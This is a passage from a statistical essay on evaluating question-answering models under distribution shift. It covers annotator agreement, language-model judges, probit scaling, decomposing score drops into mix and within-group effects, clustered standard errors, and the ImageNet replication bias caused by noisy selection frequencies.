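Leaving one reference out makes human and model scores comparable, but it only reduces the advantage that the long answer gets from the split. Averaging over all the references has the opposite problem, because a model can't match two different strings at once. The highest possible exact match is then the share of annotators who gave the most common answer: 100 per cent for a unanimous question, 67 per cent for a two-to-one split and 33 per cent when all three differ. Even a perfect reader would score lower as agreement fell. Because taking the best match favours low-agreement questions and averaging penalises them, an analyst should report both. A difference between groups that appears only under averaging could be due entirely to the scoring.

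QuAC's other precautions suit this analysis less well. Its creators exclude questions with a human F1 below 40, about 10 per cent of the data. Annotators agree least on these questions, so a study of agreement needs to keep them. QuAC also reports how often a model's F1 equals or exceeds the human F1 on the same question. That threshold is lowest where people disagree most, and without the exclusion rule, any answer would meet it on a question with a human F1 of zero.

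An independent human baseline is a better standard of comparison. In the agreement figure, Miller and colleagues plotted their own scores alongside the models'. Their answers were not used to form the agreement groups, so the grouping did not determine their scores. Human and model answers were also scored against the same references, so the earlier comparison of the two score drops could be repeated within each group.

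Collecting 1,000 answers for such a baseline takes almost 17 hours at one minute per question, not counting the 500 practice questions. Dividing those answers among three agreement groups leaves at most 333 in the smallest.

### Judging answers by meaning

If a scorer accepted every answer with the right meaning, it would matter much less which words the annotators marked. Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 human ratings comparing models' answers with SQuAD references. The raters considered 55 per cent of the non-identical pairs equivalent. Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. For example, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which type of teacher is retiring, but not if it asks who is retiring.

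The researchers then trained a small language model to imitate the ratings. Its ratings matched people's on about 90 per cent of test pairs, compared with 83 per cent for F1 with a tuned cut-off. Using all the references instead of one raised the three models' scores by about 4 points under this scorer, against 7.5 under F1. Judging by meaning therefore roughly halved the effect of extra references, but some of it remained, partly because the scorer still counted the best match.

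Large language models can now do this job without special training. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with people on 1,288 answers to 161 questions from four reading tests. The verdicts of the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, had an average correlation of 0.85 with human verdicts, compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match. Leaving the passage out of the judge's prompt raised the correlation to 0.91.

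The average covers large differences between types of answer. The correlation was 0.90 for numbers but 0.35 for occupations. In one case, the judge accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer" for the reference "actor", but the human annotator did not. The 0.35 is a rough figure because only 72 answers concerned occupations. Still, SQuAD annotators also tend to differ on answers that list too much or too little. Ho and colleagues had also discarded 39 of their original 200 questions because the reference was wrong. A study of disagreement would have to include such questions, and the judge may do worse on them.

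Studies from 2026 mostly report close agreement between model judges and people on short answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), an expert agreed with the judge on 98 of 100 answers to questions about medical images. Agreement was over 97 per cent for 500 answers in *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), and 92.8 per cent for 3,313 items in lists of facts in *ListQA* (2026). *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports agreement of 90.1 to 93.4 per cent for answers from four leading models. People also disagree with one another, as in *PEDANTS* (2024), where two annotators gave different verdicts on 12.1 per cent of 6,626 answers that had failed exact match.

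A judge with high overall accuracy can still distort a comparison between agreement groups, because its errors may be concentrated in one of them. Suppose a judge is right about 99 per cent of answers in one group and 85 per cent in another of equal size. Its overall accuracy is 92 per cent, in line with the published figures. If all its errors are rejections of good answers, the second group's score will be 15 points too low. Model judges can err in this direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge rejected 15 per cent of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only about 3 per cent of those that people rejected. It rejected some correct answers because they weren't specific enough.

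A constant error would cancel out when the analyst subtracts one test set's score from the other's, but an error that grows on unfamiliar text would look like a drop in the model's performance. The choice of judge also matters, although *MInfoVisQA* (2026) found that three judges ranked four models in the same order.

Showing the judge model the passage instead of the reference answers would break the link between annotator agreement and the score. Sekharan and colleagues tried both approaches on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. When an answer from Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro to an answerable question failed exact match, they asked a separate model to judge it.

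| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, all questions | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Non-matching answers accepted as equivalent to a reference | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| Non-matching answers accepted as complete and supported by the passage | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Overall score with partial credit for similarity to a reference | 92.8 | 91.7 |

The last row reverses the ranking in the first. The difference between the two acceptance rates matters more here, because it shows how much acceptance depends on what the judge compares the answer with. Many answers may have been correct without resembling any reference, or the judge may have been too lenient when it saw only the passage. Sekharan and colleagues had no human verdicts to decide between these explanations. The judge also accepted over 90 per cent of the two models' answers to supposedly unanswerable questions.

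Other evidence suggests that judges need references, at least for calculations. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers about solar-cell materials. Without the reference answers, two smaller open models could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Reading comprehension is easier to judge because the passage contains the evidence, but this finding is a good reason to test a judge that sees the passage and no reference answers before trusting it.

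In a comparison of agreement groups, people should check a sample of the judge's verdicts in every group, on both the original and the shifted set. With three groups and two sets, checking 200 answers per group in each set would come to 1,200, about as many as Ho and colleagues checked. The judge shouldn't also be used to cluster the annotators' answers. If it is lenient about a certain kind of question, it would put the annotators' answers in one cluster and accept the model's answer too, which would make agreement appear to predict success.

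## Comparing the drops between agreement groups

After choosing an agreement measure and a scoring rule, an analyst can calculate each group's drop by subtracting its score on the shifted set from its score on the original. Whether agreement predicts the drop depends on which scores the analyst compares and in which units. This section uses the invented example below, in which one model answers both test sets and every question has three annotators.

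| Agreement group | Share of original set | Share of shifted set | F1, original | F1, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 60% | 55% | 95 | 85 |
| Two agree | 25% | 27% | 85 | 70 |
| None agree | 15% | 18% | 70 | 50 |
| All questions | 100% | 100% | 88.75 | 74.65 |

The overall drop is 14.1 points.

### Splitting both test sets

The *within-group drop* is the difference between a group's score on the original test set and the same group's score on the shifted one. In the example, it is 10 points for unanimous questions, 15 where two annotators agree and 20 where none do. To calculate it, the analyst has to split both test sets by agreement (two-sided grouping).

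Sometimes the analyst can split only the shifted set by agreement. SQuAD's test answers are hidden, for instance, so outsiders can see only each model's overall score. The analyst might then compare every shifted group with that one score, here 88.75. The table shows the drops this one-sided grouping gives in the example, and the drops it would give if the shift had affected all groups equally or not at all.

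| Agreement group | Within-group drop | One-sided drop | One-sided drop if every group lost 10 points | One-sided drop if no group lost anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 10 | 3.75 | 3.75 | −6.25 |
| Two agree | 15 | 18.75 | 13.75 | 3.75 |
| None agree | 20 | 38.75 | 28.75 | 18.75 |

The one-sided drop for the lowest group is about ten times that for unanimous questions, although the real ratio is two to one. A uniform ten-point drop also looks steeply graded. Even with no drop at all, the lowest group seems to lose almost 19 points. The reason is that

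one-sided drop = within-group drop + (overall original score − group's original score)

The term in brackets measures how hard the group already was, regardless of the shift. That difficulty is the subject of claim (a), but including the term adds it to the quantity that claim (b) is about. In the example, this adds 25 points more to the lowest-agreement group than to the unanimous one.

Miller and colleagues' agreement figure has this problem if they used each model's overall test score for all three groups. A plot of a small shift can reveal this method. Unanimous questions are easier than average, so plotting scores on them against overall scores tends to place them above the diagonal, as though models had improved on the new set.

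Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) show how much the choice can matter with real data in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark on which models assign photographs to 1,000 categories. At least ten workers saw each image with its proposed category and selected the image if they thought it belonged. The share who selected an image is its *selection frequency*, which corresponds to annotator agreement. The average selection frequency was similar in the new set (0.73) and the original (0.71), yet models' accuracy was an average of 11.8 points lower on the new set.

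The researchers sorted images into five bins by selection frequency and plotted the results in three ways. For images that 40 to 60 per cent of workers had selected, they found the following:

- When they split only the new set, accuracy in this bin was about 30 points below the models' overall original accuracy.
- When they split the original set and compared it with its own overall accuracy, this bin was already 10 to 15 points below. No shift was involved.
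- When they split both sets, the drop was about 20 points in the middle bins.

Between a third and a half of the 30-point gap therefore existed before anyone changed the test set. The two-sided plot also has a different shape, with the smallest drops, 5 to 10 points, in both the highest and the lowest bins. On these images, the drop did not grow steadily as agreement fell, at least in percentage points.

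For SQuAD, the public development set makes two-sided grouping possible.

### The order of the groups depends on the scale

With both sets split, the drops in the example rise from 10 to 15 to 20 points as agreement falls, which seems to support claim (b). But drops can be measured in ways other than points, so the table gives the same three drops on four scales, treating 100 minus F1 as the error rate.

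| Scale | Unanimous (95 to 85) | Two agree (85 to 70) | None agree (70 to 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Share of the original score lost | 10.5% | 17.6% | 28.6% |
| Factor by which errors multiply | 3 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Loss on the probit scale | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Errors triple on unanimous questions, from 5 to 15 per cent, but less than double where no annotators agree, so the order of the groups reverses when measured by the relative increase in errors. Unanimous questions also lose the most on the probit scale, where the other two groups lose almost the same amount. When Miller and colleagues reported proportionally smaller drops on questions with higher agreement, they may have meant as a proportion of the score. As a proportion of the errors, the drops could be larger on those questions.

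The *probit scale* replaces a score with the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. A score of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. Moving from 84 to 97.7 therefore counts as much as moving from 50 to 84, which reflects how hard it is to remove the last few errors.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which this scale arises naturally. Each test item has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A model with skill s gets an item right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Averaging over the items gives

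accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit of the accuracy is the part inside the outer brackets. If a shift makes every question harder by the same amount d, the mean rises to μ + d, the spread stays the same, and the probit falls by d / √(σ² + 1). This loss doesn't depend on the starting score, so agreement groups with the same spread all lose the same amount on the probit scale, even if their average difficulties differ.

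The same probit loss lowers each group's score by a different number of points, depending on where the group starts. A loss of 0.55 would take 8.7 points from a group that starts at 95, 16.3 from one at 85 and 21.0 from one at 70. These drops are close to the 10, 15 and 20 points in the example, so a shift that affects all questions equally on the probit scale could produce nearly the whole pattern. The drop in points is largest for groups that start a little above 50 and shrinks below that. A group that starts at 30, for example, would lose 15.9 points. This might explain why Recht and colleagues found the smallest drops in both the highest and the lowest bins.

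Scores from the SQuAD study show the same effect between models. On the Amazon reviews, BERT-Large fell from 92.7 to 80.8, and an older model, AllenNLP BiDAF, fell from 77.2 to 56.2. The two drops are nearly equal on the probit scale, at 0.58 for BERT-Large and 0.59 for BiDAF, although BiDAF looks far more fragile in points because it lost 21.0 and BERT-Large lost 11.9.

These two models are typical. Miller and colleagues also fitted their lines on the probit scale.

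| New test set | Slope, points | Slope, probit | R², points | R², probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

A slope of 1 means that strong and weak models lose the same amount. On Amazon, the slope falls from 1.36 in points to 0.95 on the probit scale, so most of the stronger models' apparent advantage disappears. On Reddit, weaker models lose more in points, but stronger models lose more on the probit scale. If agreement groups behave like models, differences in their starting scores could create a similar pattern in their drops.

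That condition needs testing, because the evidence for the probit scale comes from comparing models, not groups of questions. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) supports the scale for image models, reporting an R² of 0.98 in percentage points and 1.0 on the probit scale for two replicated image sets. But a good fit doesn't prove that the difficulty model is right, and Recht and colleagues warn against treating that model as the true explanation. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) suggests that the good probit fit might be a coincidence. The probit scale can also fail to make the relationship linear. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the relationship stayed curved on datasets with spurious correlations, where a feature happens to accompany the right answer in training but doesn't determine it.

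F1 also complicates the comparison because it averages partial credit, so it isn't the probability of a right answer. An analyst who wants to use the probit scale should repeat the comparison with exact match, which is the proportion of answers that match a reference answer.

### Choosing a scale by the decision

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Two factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, as when the effect of a shift depends on annotator agreement. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14, so whether the two changes are equal depends on whether they are measured in speed or in time.

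Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if rescaling the scores without changing their order can remove it. The interaction in the example is removable, because a scale that spaced the scores 50, 70, 85 and 95 equally would give all three groups the same drop. The only interactions that remain under every such rescaling are those in which the order changes or a group's score stays the same. If the score on unanimous questions stayed at 95 or rose while the lowest group's fell from 70 to 50, no such rescaling could make the two changes equal.

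Most real shifts will lower every group's score and leave unanimous questions the easiest, so the analyst has to choose a scale for comparing the drops, such as absolute or relative change. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) argue in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that the choice should depend on the decision being made. They simulate a company whose mentoring scheme reduces resignations from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent among remote staff and from 46.0 to 32.1 per cent among staff on site. The scheme prevents more resignations per hundred staff on site (13.9 against 3.4), but a larger share of resignations among remote staff (76 per cent against 30). A company that wants to keep as many people as possible should mentor the staff on site.

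Evaluators of a question-answering model face similar choices:

- Someone planning how many extra mistakes to expect should use points. If F1 were the share of answers that are right, the example's shift would add 100 mistakes per 1,000 unanimous questions and 200 per 1,000 questions in the lowest group.
- Someone who has been accepting answers to unanimous questions unchecked, because only one in twenty was wrong, should look at the error factor. Three in twenty are now wrong, so this group's old error rate has become the most misleading of the three.
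- Someone who wants to know whether unfamiliar text is especially hard on contested questions, beyond the fact that models already did worse on them, should use the probit scale or something like it.

Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting several scales where more than one is defensible. That takes little work here, because readers can convert one scale into another using the table of group scores. The scales largely agree near 50 per cent and diverge most near 100 per cent, where strong models score on unanimous questions.

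### Separating the mix from the drops

Within-group drops leave out one part of the overall fall. In the example, unanimous questions make up 60 per cent of the original set but 55 per cent of the shifted one, so the shifted set would be slightly harder even if no group's score had changed. Write w for a group's share of the questions and s for its score. Then

overall drop = Σ (w_orig − w_shift) · s_orig + Σ w_shift · (s_orig − s_shift)

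The first sum is the *mix effect*. It uses the same reweighting that Miller and colleagues applied to answer types. With the original scores and the shifted shares, the model would score 87.8, so the change in mix accounts for 88.75 − 87.8 = 0.95 points. The second sum combines the within-group drops:

0.55 × 10 + 0.27 × 15 + 0.18 × 20 = 13.15

The two sums add up to the 14.1 points. The terms of the second sum are 5.5, 4.05 and 3.6, so unanimous questions contribute the most to the overall fall, even though their average drop is the smallest. An engineer who worked only on contested questions would not address this largest contribution.

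The drop can be split in more than one way. If the analyst instead weights the within-group drops by the original shares, the within-group part is 12.75 points and the mix effect is 1.35. Both versions are correct, and they differ because the shares and the scores both change between the test sets. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) avoids favouring either test set by comparing the scores on a shared distribution. In the example, using shares halfway between the two sets would give a mix effect of 1.15 points and a within-group part of 12.95. The choice hardly matters when the versions differ this little, but if they differ a lot, the analyst should report the range.

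Economists use a closely related method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to separate differences in composition from differences in outcome. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) links that method to model evaluation and adds estimates of uncertainty, which matter because the shares and the group scores both come from samples.

The estimates from the manual-review counts in the previous section allow a rough calculation of the mix effect on the Amazon reviews. If the review covered every unanimous question, these questions made up 47.4 per cent of new Wikipedia and 47.3 per cent of Amazon. If it covered only part of each set, they made up about 67 per cent of new Wikipedia and 72 per cent of Amazon. Suppose that the groups had the original scores from the invented example, so that unanimous questions scored 15.6 points above the average of the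 rest. The change in mix would then lower the Amazon score by 0.02 points with the first pair of shares, or raise it by 0.8 points with the second. By comparison, the average drop on Amazon was 15.9 points larger than on new Wikipedia.

The counts don't show how the remaining questions divide between the lower two groups, and that division could have changed. Even if the remaining 53 per cent had all moved from "two agree" to "none agree", that alone would have lowered the overall score by only 7.9 points at the example's scores. The public Amazon data rule out a change that large, since many of those questions have two matching answers.

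These conclusions are inferred from published totals, and the groups' true scores could be further apart than the invented ones. Counting the questions in each agreement group in the public files would give each group's share. With those shares and the models' development-set scores by group, the formula above would give the actual mix effect. The evidence so far suggests that most of the Amazon drop happened within agreement groups, but it doesn't show whether the lower-agreement groups lost more.

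### Testing the interaction

A regression can test whether the groups' drops differ by more than chance, and whether something else about the questions explains the difference. Let S be 1 for a question in the shifted set and 0 otherwise. Let T be 1 if two annotators agree, and N be 1 if none do. For the example, the fitted equation is

F1 = 95 − 10T − 25N − 10S − 5(T × S) − 10(N × S)

The coefficients on T and N correspond to claim (a), that the lower groups score 10 and 25 points below the unanimous group on the original set. The coefficient on S is the ten-point drop on unanimous questions. The last two terms, the interactions, correspond to claim (b), that the drop is 5 points larger where two annotators agree and 10 points larger where none agree.

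The same kind of equation can give interactions of the opposite sign when it is fitted to exact match on the probit scale. If the example's scores were exact-match rates, the interactions would be about +0.10 and +0.08, because unanimous questions lose the most on that scale. The analyst should therefore choose the scale that suits the question before seeing the results.

#### Controls need their own interactions

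If low-agreement questions tend to have longer answers, and models are especially inaccurate at marking where long answers end in rambling reviews, agreement would seem to predict the drop even though answer length was responsible. Sensible controls include the type of answer (such as date, person or clause) and the length of the reference answers.

Each of these control variables also needs its own interaction with the shift. Adding the variables alone accounts for long answers scoring lower everywhere, but not for their scores falling further under the shift, which is the possibility that needs ruling out.

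Rohrer and Arslan demonstrate this with simulated data on a stress-reduction course. The course seems to help neurotic people more, with an interaction of 0.38 between the course and neuroticism. Women are more neurotic on average, and the course helps women more. Controlling for gender barely changes the interaction, which is then 0.33. When the regression also allows the course's effect to vary by gender, the interaction with neuroticism falls to −0.02.

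For the SQuAD sets, the full equation in the notation of the statistical language R might be

score ~ shift * (agreement + answer_type + answer_length)

where the asterisk tells the software to include each variable and its interaction with the shift. A large agreement interaction without controls that vanishes with them would mean that agreement was standing in for length or type. It might still be a handy predictor. An evaluator who only wants a warning doesn't need to know why it works, but could get the same warning from answer length, which takes one annotator to measure instead of three.

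Questions can also be grouped by properties other than agreement. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for detecting subgroups on which performance drops disproportionately under a shift. If this method repeatedly found groups defined by answer type and not by agreement, that would be evidence against treating agreement as special.

#### Questions that share a passage

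Ordinary confidence intervals assume that questions are drawn independently. SQuAD's questions are not, because workers wrote up to five about each paragraph, and many paragraphs come from the same article. A model that misinterprets an article on particle physics may get many of the questions about it wrong.

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, names SQuAD among the tests with this problem. (He isn't the Miller who led the SQuAD study.) His correction adds the products of the deviations of every pair of questions in the same cluster:

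SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions and s̄ is their mean score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j that share a cluster. If scores on questions about the same passage tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 clusters, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

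The SQuAD development set takes about 220 questions from each of its 48 articles, while the Amazon set takes about five from each of its 1,909 reviews. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard approximation for the effect of this clustering, which multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With an invented ρ of just 0.02, the standard error of the overall score would grow by a factor of 2.3 on the development set and 1.04 on Amazon. The original scores, which are usually reported without an interval, could then be less certain than the Amazon scores.

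Suppose the example's two test sets were as large as SQuAD's development set and the Amazon set, and that each answer was either right or wrong. Ignoring clustering, the lowest-agreement group would lose 10 points more than the unanimous questions, give or take 3.4, and 5 points more than the middle group, give or take 3.9. If clustering doubled the standard errors, the 10-point difference would still exceed its margin of error, but the 5-point difference would not. On the probit scale, the 0.10 difference between the unanimous and middle groups would have a margin of about 0.10 even without clustering, so the apparent reversal might be due to chance.

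A bootstrap is the easiest way to get intervals for every quantity in this section. In each round, the analyst draws 48 articles from the original set and 1,909 reviews from the shifted set, with replacement, and includes all the questions that belong to each one drawn. The analyst then recalculates the shares, the within-group drops and the mix effect. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the results for each quantity is its interval. *evalci* (2026) provides software that resamples whole clusters, such as these articles and reviews.

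Forty-eight articles are barely enough for clustered standard errors. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters, below which these errors tend to be too small. For small groups, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian method that models the clusters directly, after finding that the standard intervals performed poorly.

#### Many models, one set of questions

Because all the models answer the same questions, testing 100 models doesn't provide 100 times as much evidence about agreement. The simplest solution is to average each question's score over all the models and run the regression with one row per question.

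To keep the question-answering models separate, an analyst can use a mixed model, a regression that gives each article and each question its own random offset. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends including both. It compares six models on 1,497 exam questions in 14 subjects. Allowing only for subject gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models. Allowing for individual questions as well reduced it to 0.0130, because both models had answered the same questions.

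In a study of agreement, the question term has the opposite effect and generally widens the interval. The comparison is between different questions, not between models on the same question, and the term prevents 100 answers to one question from counting as 100 questions. Leaving it out would make almost any agreement effect look significant. Mandujano Reyes also warns that when clustering is weak, the software can estimate both random terms as zero and return an ordinary regression without warning, so the analyst should check the estimated variances.

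### What would support claim (b)

A within-group drop that grows as agreement falls would support claim (b), provided the interval for the interaction excludes zero. The result should hold for more than one shift and under both scoring rules recommended in the previous section, the best match over all references and the average over them. An analyst who tests two interactions on each of four new sets makes eight comparisons and should correct for that. *evalci* includes Holm's procedure, a common correction.

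A larger drop in points among the lower-agreement groups would be enough for someone who needs to plan for extra mistakes. It wouldn't show that contested questions are more sensitive to unfamiliar text, because a lower starting score can produce the same pattern. To show that, the lower-agreement groups would also have to lose more on the probit scale, and the interaction would have to remain after adding the controls. The invented example shows the larger drop in points but doesn't support the stronger conclusion. With only three annotators, some questions also end up in the wrong group by chance, which can distort the result on either scale.

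The SQuAD study's data would allow all these tests, although its agreement figure does not.

### Predicting a new shift

An interaction fitted to the Amazon reviews may not hold for other shifts. To find out whether agreement predicts drops, the analyst has to test it on a shift that wasn't used in the fitting. One way is to fit the equation to three of the new sets, predict the group drops on the fourth, and repeat until each set has been held out once. Holding back a random half of the Amazon questions wouldn't be enough, because both halves come from the same shift.

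The prediction needs to be compared with an alternative. Suppose an analyst has fitted the example above and then considers another invented shift, on which the score for unanimous questions falls from 95 to 90. The analyst now has to predict the new scores for the other groups, which start at 85 and 70 as before.

| Basis for the prediction | Drop where two agree | Drop where none agree |
|---|---|---|
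| Same drop in every group | 5 | 5 |
| Same ratios between drops as in the fitted example (10 : 15 : 20) | 7.5 | 10 |
| Same probit loss in every group | 10.0 | 13.6 |

The rule in the last row uses agreement only to sort questions into groups with different starting scores, and treats the shift as equally hard on every group. If this rule predicted the drops best, agreement would be useful mainly for identifying questions on which the model was already weak. The model's scores on the original set could identify those questions without annotators. Agreement adds something only if a prediction based on it beats this rule on shifts that the analyst hasn't used.

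Even if a test like this succeeded, evaluators couldn't predict the size of a drop from the agreement pattern alone, because every prediction in the table starts from a known five-point drop on unanimous questions. They could measure the drop on unanimous questions first, since one answer is usually enough to mark them, and then use the fitted pattern to predict the drops on the other questions. Predicting the whole drop before running any model would still depend on claim (c), for which the SQuAD study provides only four data points.

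## How few annotators distort the comparison

A question's agreement group depends partly on chance. Three people can happen to mark the same words for an unclear question, and one careless worker can spoil the agreement on a clear one. These errors don't always cancel out in a comparison of two test sets. The best-studied case is a new test set for ImageNet. By one estimate, more than two thirds of the drop in accuracy came from images that were harder for people than they had appeared from ten judgements per image.

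### What three matching answers show

Suppose a test set contains only clear and unclear questions. Each annotator gives the most common answer with probability 0.95 on a clear question and 0.6 on an unclear one. All other answers differ from one another, so three annotators match only if they all give the most common answer. That happens on 0.95³ = 86 per cent of clear questions and 0.6³ = 22 per cent of unclear ones.

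How many unanimous questions are unclear depends on how many unclear questions the test set contains. If 80 per cent of all questions are clear, the unclear share of the unanimous ones is

(0.2 × 0.216) / (0.2 × 0.216 + 0.8 × 0.857) = 0.059

or about 6 per cent. If only half of all questions are clear, it is 20 per cent. Unanimous questions in the second set are therefore more than three times as likely to be unclear, although the annotators are equally reliable in both.

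The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of annotators.

| Annotators, all matching | Unclear share of unanimous questions, if 80% of all questions are clear | Unclear share, if 50% are clear | Share of clear questions that are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 29% | 90% |
| 3 | 6% | 20% | 86% |
| 5 | 2% | 9% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1% | 60% |

The first row matters because some Amazon questions have only two answers. The last column shows that requiring a larger panel to be unanimous excludes many clear questions, since ten annotators would all agree on only 60 per cent of them. Accepting questions with at least nine matching answers out of ten works better. This keeps 91 per cent of the clear questions, and unclear questions make up 1 per cent of those accepted in the first set and 5 per cent in the second.

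### False drops and hidden ones

These errors can create a within-group drop where none exists. Suppose a model scores 95 on clear questions and 70 on unclear ones, on both the original and the shifted set. The only change is that the share of clear questions falls from 80 to 50 per cent. An analyst who can see only whether the three answers match would get these results:

| Agreement group | Share of original set | Share of shifted set | Score, original | Score, shifted | Apparent drop |
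|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three match | 73% | 54% | 93.5 | 90.0 | 3.5 |
| Fewer than three match | 27% | 46% | 80.5 | 73.8 | 6.7 |
| All questions | 100% | 100% | 90.0 | 82.5 | 7.5 |

The model does exactly as well as before on both kinds of question, so the whole 7.5-point drop is a mix effect. Yet the lower group seems to lose almost twice as many points as the higher group, as claim (b) predicts. If the drop is split by the observed groups, only 2.5 points appear as a mix effect and the other 5 as drops within the groups. The probit scale removes the difference between the groups, but each still appears to lose about 0.2.

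Having few annotators can also make a real difference look smaller. Suppose that 80 per cent of questions are clear in both sets, and that the shift lowers the model's score by 10 points on clear questions and 20 on unclear ones. The measured drop would then be 10.6 points for the unanimous group and 15.8 for the other. That gap is about half the real difference, because each group contains some questions that belong in the other.

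A false drop of the first kind also lowers the share of unanimous questions, here from 73 to 54 per cent. Judging by the rough totals from Miller and colleagues' manual checks, that share appears not to have fallen between the new Wikipedia and Amazon sets. If the annotators were equally careful on both sets, clear questions were about equally common in both, and misplaced questions would explain little of the difference between the Wikipedia and Amazon drops.

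### A matched test set that didn't match

Recht and colleagues wanted their new ImageNet test set to be about as easy for people as the original. They downloaded 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, expecting about a tenth to be good enough. Workers judged them in grids of 48, one category at a time. Each grid included at least three original ImageNet images from the same category, so the same workers judged both old and new images.

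The researchers then matched the two sets by selection frequency, the share of workers who select an image. Within each category, they sorted the original images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. Nearly everyone had selected the new images for "African elephant", while fewer workers had selected some of those for "nail", because workers often confused the fastener with fingernails.

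Most models lost 11 to 14 percentage points on this matched set. The researchers also built two easier sets from the same candidates. One used images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other used the ten most frequently selected images in each category.

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 |
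| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The researchers checked every image by hand and removed those with wrong labels, so mislabelled images don't explain the drop. Changing only the selection rule moved average accuracy by about 14 points, which is strong evidence that claim (a) holds for images.

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. Interpolating between the last two rows suggests that models did as well on the new images only when their frequency reached about 0.9. The same frequency therefore seemed to mean different things in the two sets.

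The same puzzle appears in the previous section's plot, which splits both sets into bins by selection frequency. Accuracy was lower on the new set in all five bins, even though images in the same bin had similar measured frequencies. This doesn't rule out selection frequency as the main cause of the drop, because the bins rest on about ten judgements per image, and two images in the same bin may differ in how many people would select them.

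### Why ten judgements were too few

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020) traced much of the puzzle to this noise. They distinguish an image's observed selection frequency from its true one, the share of all possible workers who would select it. Consider a Flickr candidate with an observed frequency of 0.75. Most candidates were poor, so this one probably scored above its true frequency by chance. An original ImageNet image had already passed a similar test years earlier, so its true frequency is probably higher than that of a candidate with the same observed frequency. Matching images on observed frequency therefore tends to pair original images with worse new ones.

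The researchers compare this to matching two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, while those in the second are fair. Someone tosses each coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. The two groups now have identical records, so only new tosses can distinguish them.

#### The mixture formula

Engstrom and colleagues show the size of the effect in a simplified model. They describe the true frequencies with beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The candidates follow Beta(α, β), and the original images follow Beta(α + 1, β), which leans towards higher frequencies. When n workers judge each image and the researchers match on the results, the new test set has the distribution

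n / (n + α + β) · (original images) + (α + β) / (n + α + β) · (candidates)

The matched set's distribution is therefore a mix of the target distribution (the original images) and the starting distribution (the candidates). When α and β are both 2, the average true frequency is 0.5 for the candidates and 0.6 for the original images.

| Workers per image | Weight on the intended distribution | Weight on the candidates | Average true frequency (target 0.600) |
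|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 57% | 0.543 |
| 10 | 71% | 29% | 0.571 |
| 40 | 91% | 9% | 0.591 |

The formula follows from the probability that an image is accepted. If the researchers knew an image's true frequency s, they would accept it with a probability proportional to s. Using n noisy judgements, they accept it with a probability proportional to ns + α. With three workers, an image that nobody would select is still accepted 40 per cent as often as one that everybody would select (2 against 5). With forty workers, the figure is 5 per cent (2 against 42).

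#### Measuring the images again

Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new judgements for every image in the matched set and in a sample of the original images. On these judgements, the matched set had an average selection frequency of 80.7 per cent, 4.5 points below the original images' 85.2 per cent. The old judgements had put the matched set 2 points higher than the original images.

Both averages were higher than before, probably because the researchers paid more and accepted only workers with a good record. This change is unlikely to explain the gap between the sets, because every grid mixed old and new images and the workers didn't know which was which.

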